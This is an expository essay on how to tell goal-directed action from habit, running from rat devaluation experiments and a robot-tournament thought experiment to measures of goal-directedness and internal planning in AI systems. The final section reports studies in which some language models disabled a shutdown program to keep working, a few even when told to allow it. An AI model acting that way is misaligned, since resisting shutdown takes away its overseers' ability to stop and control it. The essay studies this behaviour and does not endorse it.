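Rats do not always combine the two. Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single bout of illness, thirsty rats kept pressing for sucrose unless they had tasted it again first. They seemed to need that taste to find out that they now disliked it. Robert Rescorla's rats, however, pressed less even without another taste. To explain the difference, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for one drink of sucrose. Rats that were ill straight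 after the drink later did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again after their illness also did less of the first action. A test can therefore give the wrong result if the animal hasn't yet registered that the outcome has lost its value.

After moderate training, rats stop working for spoiled food, but after much longer training they keep pressing the lever for it. Dickinson attributed this change to what the rats experience during training rather than to the amount of practice itself. A rat that has pressed steadily for weeks gets food steadily, so it no longer experiences how the amount of food varies with the amount of pressing. Even after limited training, rats kept pressing for spoiled food if their rate of pressing had little effect on the rate of reward. He concluded that the same activity can be an action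 or a habit, depending on how the animal learned it.

### The search for habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported evidence that practice turns people's actions into habits too. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they wanted no more. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day.

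*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised with each warning signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one of the two electrodes, told the students, and found that extra practice made no difference to whether they still pressed the pedal for that wrist.

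Two of the other experiments closely copied Tricomi's. In one, the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times during training and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both groups pressed less for the snack they no longer wanted. In the other, the averages were 11,407 and 2,105, with the same result. In both experiments, a statistical comparison gave moderate evidence that the extra training had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation.

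De Wit and colleagues suggest a reason for the discrepancy. Tricomi's participants heard on their first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food. The one-day group took the test soon afterwards, but the three-day group took it two days later and may have forgotten the instruction. In the two replication attempts, everyone heard it every day.

Other researchers have since produced habits in people by taking the experiment out of the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' phones, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players, who got the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. This fits Dickinson's view that the amount of practice doesn't matter, though it doesn't confirm his explanation. People clearly have habits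 outside experiments, so the earlier failures reflect the difficulty of creating one in the laboratory more than they reflect human nature.

### Cancelling the points

Suppose the four robots enter a tournament. When an opponent staggers, a robot can knock the opponent down with a blow of its right arm, which scores 1 point, or step back, which saves battery power worth 0.2 points. All four robots strike, but for different reasons. The scripted robot's programmer wrote the blow into its sequence, and the rule-following robot has a rule to strike anyone who staggers. The habit-trained robot practised with a learning rate of 0.1, and 20 scoring blows raised its stored value for striking to 0.88, while its value for stepping back is about 0.2. The planning robot has learned that blows cause knockdowns and that knockdowns score, so it calculates a value of 1 for striking and 0.2 for stepping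 back.

The organisers now announce, by a signal that every robot can receive, that knockdowns no longer score. Each robot then faces one more staggering opponent. The planning robot changes the score for a knockdown from 1 to 0, finds that stepping back is better, and steps back. The other three strike. The script and the rules don't take the announcement into account, and the habit-trained robot's stored value changes only in response to rewards for its own actions.

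The experimenter has to look at the first choice after the announcement, because the two robots' later choices can look the same. Each blow that scores nothing reduces the habit-trained robot's stored value by a tenth, so after 15 such blows the value is about 0.18 and the robot steps back too. An observer who saw only that later choice would think it had understood the announcement as well as the planning robot had.

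Two precautions carry over from the animal experiments. The experimenter should check that the robot received the news, just as rats may need to taste the food again. She should also repeat the test with an announcement that changes nothing, such as the name of a new sponsor. If the planning robot stepped back after that announcement too, it would be reacting to announcements in general.

Devaluation mainly tests for desire. To test more directly for belief, the organisers can restore the points and bring in opponents who fall whether or not anyone hits them. Psychologists call this *contingency degradation*. A simple measure of contingency is the chance of the outcome with the act minus the chance without it. In the earlier bouts this was 1 − 0 = 1, and now it is 1 − 1 = 0. In the animal version, experimenters start feeding the rat whatever it does, and the rat presses the lever less.

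To test the robots, the organisers let all four watch 20 of these opponents fall untouched in other robots' bouts, and then send them into the ring. The planning robot predicts that its own opponent will fall anyway. Striking is still worth 1, but stepping back is now worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so it steps back. The habit-trained robot received no reward while watching, so its values haven't changed and it strikes. If it had learned by taking part, it might have tried stepping back occasionally and found that this brought a higher reward, and the test would not have separated the two robots. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports a problem with using the test on people.

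Blocking the usual means tests whether the robot will find another way to the same result. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in the 1930s that behaviour has to be understood by its aim. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) credits him with breaking away from the view of animals as chains of stimulus and response. That view could not easily explain why behaviour stays organised around an aim when the surroundings change. In the tournament, the organisers lock every robot's right arm. A leg sweep would also knock the opponent down, but none of the robots has ever used one in a fight. The planning robot will sweep if it can use its model to predict what its legs can do. The habit-trained robot will still try to strike with its locked arm, because that blow has the highest value.

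| Robot | Knockdowns no longer score | Opponents fall anyway | Right arm locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Fails: strikes | Fails: strikes | Fails: drives the locked arm |
| Rule-following | Fails: strikes | Fails: strikes | Fails: drives the locked arm |
| Habit-trained | Fails: strikes until its stored value has fallen | Fails: strikes | Fails: tries the arm until its stored value has fallen |
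| Planning | Passes: steps back | Passes, if it can learn from watching | Passes, if its model covers leg sweeps |

The conditions in the last row matter because a robot could fail the contingency test and still have a goal. A planning robot with a fixed model supplied by its designers would fail because nothing it observed could change its predictions, but it would still be striking in order to score, based on an outdated belief. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* makes a similar point about people. Their goal-directed action can be impaired because they do not know what an action causes, misjudge the value of the result, or fail to put the two together.

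### The wasp and the cricket

Philosophers' favourite example of a script that looks like a goal is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to look around, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to look around again. In the popular version, she will do this forever. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963, with 40 repetitions, and Dennett retold it or referred to it for 30 years. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical.

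Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, checked the original reports and found that they had never been so clear. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who devised the test and published it in 1879, did move one wasp's cricket 40 times. But when he tested a second colony of the same species, the wasps caught on after a few attempts and dragged their crickets straight in. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions, which suited his view that God had fixed each species' instincts. George and Elizabeth Peckham, who were Darwinians, repeated the test with an American species around 1900. Their wasp went through her routine four times, then took the prey directly into the nest on the fifth.

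A popular biology book of 1931 gave both results in one paragraph. Wooldridge, who seems to have taken the story from that book, left out the Peckhams and did not name Fabre, which made the story hard for his readers to check.

Later studies also produced mixed results. In the 1980s Jane Brockmann ran the test on 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to 15 times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the routine, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann also thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had pointed out in the 1950s that some wasps go inside to turn round. If the visit serves a purpose each time, it is not stupid to repeat it.

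Giving up a routine after a few attempts doesn't show that a wasp has a goal, just as stopping after 15 wasted blows doesn't show that the habit-trained robot has one. Teschner's wasp number 91 is a better candidate, because she passed something like a test with the usual means blocked. Her burrow was on a steep sandy slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times before she could turn and grab it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front end, dragged it above the opening, and held it with her legs while she turned round. This is one wasp on one occasion, and she may have been lucky with her grip.

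Keijzer suspects that the wasp story survives partly because people automatically sort what they see into agents and other things, and are struck when something moves from one group to the other. Its readers take an animal for a machine just as quickly as Heider and Simmel's students took cardboard triangles for people.

### Planning in two steps

Devaluation yields one informative choice before the agent starts to learn from new feedback. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the *two-step task*, which yields hundreds of informative choices. The task separates planning from *model-free* learning, which is how the habit-trained robot learns.

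On each round, the participant first chooses between A and B. A usually leads to second stage X, and B to second stage Y. According to *Active inference and the two-step task*, each choice leads to its usual stage with a probability of 0.7 and to the other with a probability of 0.3. At X or Y, the participant makes another choice and either wins or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly, so it helps to keep learning.

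The informative rounds are those with a rare transition. Suppose a player chooses A, lands unexpectedly at Y and wins. All values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. A model-free player credits A with the win and raises its value to 0.55, so it chooses A again. A planner credits Y, raising *its* value to 0.55, and works out the value of each first choice:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.515

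B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.535

It switches to B, even though A has just led to a win, because B is more likely to lead back to Y. After a common transition, both players would repeat a winning choice, so those rounds don't separate them.

People's choices mix both patterns, perhaps partly because planning brings little extra reward in the original game. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, a later version rewards planning more, and some of the data come from people who played both. Someone who seems to act from habit in the original may have decided that planning was not worth the effort.

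In the phone study, participants' planning scores were related neither to habit nor to goal-directed behaviour, even though one would expect good planners in this game to do well on devaluation tests too. Greater sensitivity to devaluation was instead associated with model-free learning. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but for now it is a reason not to treat the two tests as measuring the same ability.

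### A network that came to behave like a planner

A robot's designers know whether they gave it a planner, but they may still need these tests, as Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) showed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. To explain how the brain's prefrontal cortex might work, they used a *recurrent* network, which feeds its activity at each moment back into itself at the next. The network can therefore keep a trace of what it has just done and what resulted.

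The training was model-free, meaning that a learning rule strengthened or weakened the network's connections according to reward, without any model of what leads to what. The network faced a long series of related problems, such as choices between two options whose chances of reward were different each time. Because no single fixed preference does well on all of them, the training favoured connections that made the network's activity track which option was being rewarded and shift its choices accordingly. Eventually, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) explains, the network could do this on new problems of the same kind without any further change to its connections. The training had produced a second learning procedure that ran entirely in the network's activity.

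In an earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), such a network played a version of the two-step task. By the usual analysis, it played like a planner, even though it was trained with the kind of learning rule that the task is supposed to distinguish from planning.

The same paper warns that other interpretations are possible, and cites work by Thomas Akam and colleagues. A simple table can produce the planner's pattern without storing any prediction that B leads to Y. The habit-trained robot can treat "chose A, landed at Y, won" as a separate situation. Since Y tends to stay good for a while, choosing B in that situation wins more often than choosing A, so the robot will learn to switch from reward alone. The table needs only eight situations, because there are two first choices, two second stages and two outcomes.

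An experimenter could distinguish the table from a planner by telling both, before the next round, that A and B have swapped destinations. A planner that could use this information would change its first choice at once, while the table would need new rewards before its choice changed. The usual two-step task doesn't include this check.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports two later studies, both from that year. Ryoma Hattori and colleagues studied animals whose rewarded option kept changing. Learning between sessions depended on changes to the connections in part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on that area's ongoing activity, much as in the network. Kristopher Jensen and colleagues built a recurrent network that also learned a model of its surroundings and could use imagined experience to improve its choices. Their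 network plans in a much more literal sense, because it generates possible outcomes before it acts.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a system of networks in which planning and habit both emerge, although no designer fixed the division between them. Removing one of the networks makes the system's choices less like a planner's, as disrupting the prefrontal cortex does in people. So "habit-trained" describes how a robot learned, and a sufficiently complicated robot trained that way could still plan internally. The simple habit-trained robot in the tournament could not, because it has only its table of values.

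### What a pass or a failure proves

A programmer who knew about the devaluation test could make the rule-following robot pass it by adding one more rule, to step back if an announcement cancels the points. The robot would then be a small version of Block's lookup-table machine. No finite set of tests can rule out a script written to pass them.

If experimenters choose the test after the robot is finished, such a script has to cover every possible test in advance. If a blow could lead to any of ten outcomes, each of which might be worth something or nothing, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. A script needs a line for every combination, while a planner needs only ten values. The programmer could instead write a general rule that has the robot look up what the blow leads to and what that is now worth, and strike only if it is worth enough. But a robot that followed this rule would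 be using a record of what its act causes and a current value for the result, so it would meet Dickinson's two criteria in a simple way and would hardly be a script imitating a goal.

Failing the devaluation test can also have more than one explanation. A man who has moved house may drive to his old address after work, though he knows nobody he wants to see lives there. His drive fails the test, but he still has goals, and he will turn round when he notices. The test shows only that a goal was not controlling the drive at that moment. We can draw a stronger conclusion about the habit-trained robot because its table of values is its only way of choosing.

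If a robot keeps striking after blows stop earning points, it may be acting from habit, or it may have been trying to injure its opponents all along and never have cared about the score. To find out which, the experimenter would have to make injury worthless to the robot as well, or impossible, and see whether the blows stopped. We can investigate in the same way whether a robot like ED-209 wanted to kill, to win or to obey.

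Passing a devaluation test doesn't require much understanding either. Rats pass, and Butterfill doubts that rats reflect on reasons. He imagines Ayesha, who surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for but has no idea why it should help. If Tom had cheered up before she reached him, she would presumably not have kissed him, so her act would pass the test even though she couldn't have explained it. The planning robot steps back when the points are cancelled because the blow would no longer score. It can do that without any idea that its opponent would rather not be hit.

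## Formal measures and evidence from inside AI systems

Tests such as outcome devaluation give a pass or a fail, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score. It builds on Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with a goal if doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and it calculates how much it helps.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

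Suppose a robot stands over one fallen man after another. Half the men still hold a weapon, half have surrendered, and the robot can strike or spare each one. An observer suggests that its goal is to strike the armed men and spare the rest. To score this suggestion, MacDermott and colleagues compare two predictors. One knows nothing about the robot and gives each option a probability of 1/2. The other supposes that the robot pursues the goal, though perhaps not very competently, and gives each action *a* the probability

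$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

Here *U*(*a*) is how well the action serves the goal, and β stands for competence. If β is 0, this predictor also expects random choices. The larger β is, the more confidently it expects the best action. The observer uses whichever β predicts the robot best, and the score is the improvement over chance:

$$\text{score} = \max_\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

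The symbol 𝔼 means the average over what the robot actually does, and *n* is the number of options. If the robot has two options and acts in line with the goal a fraction *p* of the time, whichever kind of man it faces, the formula becomes

score = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

The score is measured in nats, a unit of information. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats. A robot that acts in line with the goal 50 per cent of the time scores 0, one that does so 90 per cent of the time scores 0.37, and one that always does scores 0.69. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that heads for some cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19.

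A robot that always did the opposite, sparing the armed men and striking the rest, would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely it is that the robot's results were an accident, and failing every time is as unlikely to be an accident as succeeding every time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could put a minus sign in front of scores where β is negative.

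A script can also get full marks if the circumstances never vary:

| Robot | Score if every man is armed | Score if half have surrendered |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always strikes | 0.69 | 0 |
| Strikes only armed men | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When every man is armed, the script does exactly what a robot with the goal would do. Once half the men have surrendered, it acts in line with the goal only half the time, and assuming it has the goal no longer helps predict what it does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes a system only in the circumstances tested.

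The score also depends on which goal the observer proposes. If the goal is to strike, the script scores 0.69 in both columns, because anything that behaves predictably counts as perfectly directed at that behavior. The measure is therefore more informative for goals that concern results, such as whether a dangerous man is still armed, than for goals that concern movements.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid beside a cliff. As they made more of an agent's moves random, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they made the goal easier by enlarging the target area, even for agents that played perfectly. More kinds of behaviour could then reach the goal, so reaching it was weaker evidence that an agent was trying to.

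### What a finishing blow was meant to achieve

A robot's blow can end a threat, kill a man and break his glasses, and predicting the blow accurately does not establish which of these outcomes the robot intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can distinguish them. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as willing to do something else that was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

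Suppose the planning robot stands over a stranger. As in the shooting scene, attacking scores 5 and holding back scores 4, because the man might fight again. Now suppose he is handcuffed and can't fight, whatever the robot does. Holding back then also scores 5, so by this definition the robot intended to end the threat. If instead only his glasses were certain to break, holding back would still score 4, so the robot did not intend to break them.

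His death is harder to classify. If he were certain to die of an illness that night, he could still get up and fight now, so holding back would score 4 and the robot would not have intended his death. But the robot's model might represent his death as the step by which a blow ends the threat. In that case, a guarantee that he would die immediately, with or without a blow, would raise the score for holding back to 5, and the robot would have intended to kill him as a means to an end. Ward and colleagues want their definition to count such means as intended. They say that a robot that has to get beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off in order to fetch coffee intends all these steps. Whether the planning robot meant to kill may therefore depend on how its model represents the effects of a blow, which an engineer could look up.

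People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would have been enough. Under the full definition, the outcomes she intends are therefore the smallest set that, if guaranteed whether or not she gave, would make keeping the money just as good. That set contains all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

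Researchers often can't read an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. They guarantee the outcome and watch whether the system changes what it does, as in the bouts where opponents fell whether or not a robot hit them. One example is a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program still headed there when experimenters later put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not been going there to get the coin. A version trained with coins in many places did go for the coin.

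They also told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple. This suggests that it intended the user to say "banana" in particular.

The behavioural version can give the wrong answer. In another example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or may have made avoiding harm matter more to it than being helpful. An experimenter therefore has to make sure that guaranteeing the outcome changes nothing else.

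Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if a system always finds the best option, however its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Few real systems meet these conditions. Under the behavioural version, even very simple systems can also count as having intentions. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if sunshine guarantees a warm room, so when it does turn the boiler on, it would seem to intend to warm the room. The original version avoids this because it applies only to systems that have a model of what their actions lead to.

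### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A robot that misses its target may have been aiming badly or not trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

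Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and the model is good enough at measuring to reach 18. If it reaches 17, it has made 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. A less capable model that reached only 16 could still score 1 if that was the best it could do.

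Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement was inaccurate. In one task they had to build the tallest tower they could, and in others they had to build two towers as close in height as possible, sometimes with random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages to distract them. The researchers tested each skill separately, then simulated how well a model would do on the whole task if it used every skill as well as it had in the separate tests.

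Most models fell short of their own abilities. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. In one experiment, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

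A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which would compete with careful measuring, just as an animal's need to save energy competes with its search for food. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The method is more useful than the scores because it offers a way to distinguish a robot that could not recognise a surrender from one that could have but did not make the effort.

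Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader test for people deciding how closely to supervise an AI system. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system 0 to 4 points for each of five features of its behaviour: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence. The average places the system in one of five levels, and an average of 3 is enough for the second highest. They have not yet reported results from any real system. The only system they score is an imaginary program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, which gets about 3.

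Averaging could hide a lack of foresight, the feature that matters most here. A robot that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2. That would put it in a level that Chiappetta and Mahari describe as showing foresight, although the robot could not anticipate that its blow might kill. They also recommend looking at the separate scores, which would reveal the problem. Researchers have also not agreed on what to score. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use a different list of five features, which includes learning but not foresight, and report that "agent" still has no standard definition.

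### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods measures a property of the system itself. They mainly object that goals can't be separated finely enough. When a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal might be to eat that piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from other mice. Each of these can be divided further, for example by asking whether cream cheese would do. Likewise, ED-209 may have wanted to stop Kinney, to stop him within 20 seconds, or to stop him in front of the board.

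They also object that the measures work only in simple settings. The mouse's choices are easy to model when it is alone. If a second mouse wants the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Modeling a fight between two robots would have the same problem.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave another program the strengths of each network's connections. That program did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They conclude that a score measures only how well a particular model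 fits a system, and they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations.

They raise one reply themselves, and have some sympathy for it: goals may be hard to pin down in theory and still be useful in practice. A stronger reply is that a measure can be relative and still objective. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a passenger walking down the aisle, yet its speed relative to the platform is objective. MacDermott and colleagues' score is likewise relative to a stated goal and a set of circumstances, and once those are fixed, anyone who calculates it correctly gets the same answer.

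A goal also doesn't have to be precise to be real. A woman going out for coffee may not have decided what size she wants, but she clearly isn't going out to buy shoes. If more precise descriptions of ED-209's goal predict different behaviour, further tests can distinguish them, just as tests can distinguish the goals of killing, winning and obeying.

This reply answers only part of the objection. The measure doesn't include a way to choose which goals to test, so a robot could score close to zero on every goal people tested and still be pursuing another. The experiment with 1,000 networks is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one way of reading small networks failed. Other researchers have had more success by studying what a network does while it works on a problem.

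### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player cannot pull the boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning helps. Several teams have studied networks that learned the game by model-free training, the same type of training the habit-trained robot received.

To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a *probe*, a small program for inferring some fact from the network's internal activity. Johnson and Redish did something similar when they worked out which place a rat's brain was representing. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To establish that, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

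*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that probes revealed internal plans that predicted the long-term effects of a network's moves, and that intervening on those plans changed what the network did. The plans appeared at about the same point in training that the network began to play better when given extra time to compute.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found a plan in such a network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead and helped to cause them. At the start of a level, the network sometimes paced in circles. Unlike the scripted robot's pause, this gave the network more time to compute before it made a move it could not take back, and training had rewarded the seemingly aimless pacing.

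*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, shows how such a plan develops. It found that particular parts of the network's activity represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular square. The connections between these parts encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of its world. The network extends its plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares. If a route turns out badly, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it.

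On the inner-state view, these plans are good candidates for simple intentions, because they represent what the network is going to do and help to cause it. They also answer one of Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts. A probe trained on this network could fail on another that plans quite differently, but the plans in this network would still be real. However, a plan to push a box is much simpler than a plan to spare a man, and these networks represent nothing beyond their puzzles.

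### Plans in language models

Language models write one word at a time, but at least some can plan further ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activity already represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model ended the line with a different rhyme and wrote different words leading up to it.

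Navigation tests have given less clear results. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. It did worse on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

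The model could also be distracted. In grids where it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. They suspect the model had learned from its training texts that keys in games are worth having.

A probe could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's activity, with about 70 per cent of squares correct. It usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position, but was poor at finding walls. The researchers checked the model's moves against both this map and the real grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. The model may therefore have been trying to reach the goal when it made many of its mistakes, like a man who walks the wrong way to the station because he has misremembered the street.

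The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The model could move in only four directions, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. On average, its moves also matched the best route on the real grid slightly more often than the best route on the decoded map, so the probe evidently missed some of the model's information about the grid.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans in the model's internal activity. A probe could identify the model's next move 66 per cent of the time from its activity just after it had reasoned about the grid, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was only 41.5 per cent using activity from before the reasoning, but probes using that earlier activity were better at predicting longer sequences. They got the first five moves exactly right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model seems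 to begin with a vague plan for the whole route and then concentrate on the next step.

Altering this activity did not reliably change the model's behaviour. The researchers replaced parts of it with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer where the probes had worked had no effect. The map and the plans may be spread through the network, or the probes may have found information that the model does not use to choose its moves. The evidence that plans affect behaviour is therefore stronger for the Sokoban networks and the rhymes than for this model's routes.

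### Why did some models resist being shut down?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program and kept working. A few did so even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

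Researchers at Google DeepMind suggested that the models interfered because their instructions conflicted. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and it was unclear which mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. This is hard to explain if those models had a strong desire to survive, since a sentence about priorities would give them no reason to lose it.

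In further experiments by Palisade, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain much of the original behaviour, but not all of it. Some models also resisted more when told that they would never run again. That might reflect a concern for survival, or only their training on many stories in which machines fight to stay on.

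The two explanations also overlap. Ward and colleagues' coffee robot resists being switched off and intends to stay on, but only because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise. A language model could likewise intend to prevent a shutdown just to finish its maths problems. Their definition suggests testing this by guaranteeing that another computer will finish the problems and making sure the model registers this. If the model then allows the shutdown, it was probably trying to stay on to finish the task. If it still resists, finishing the task can't be its only reason.
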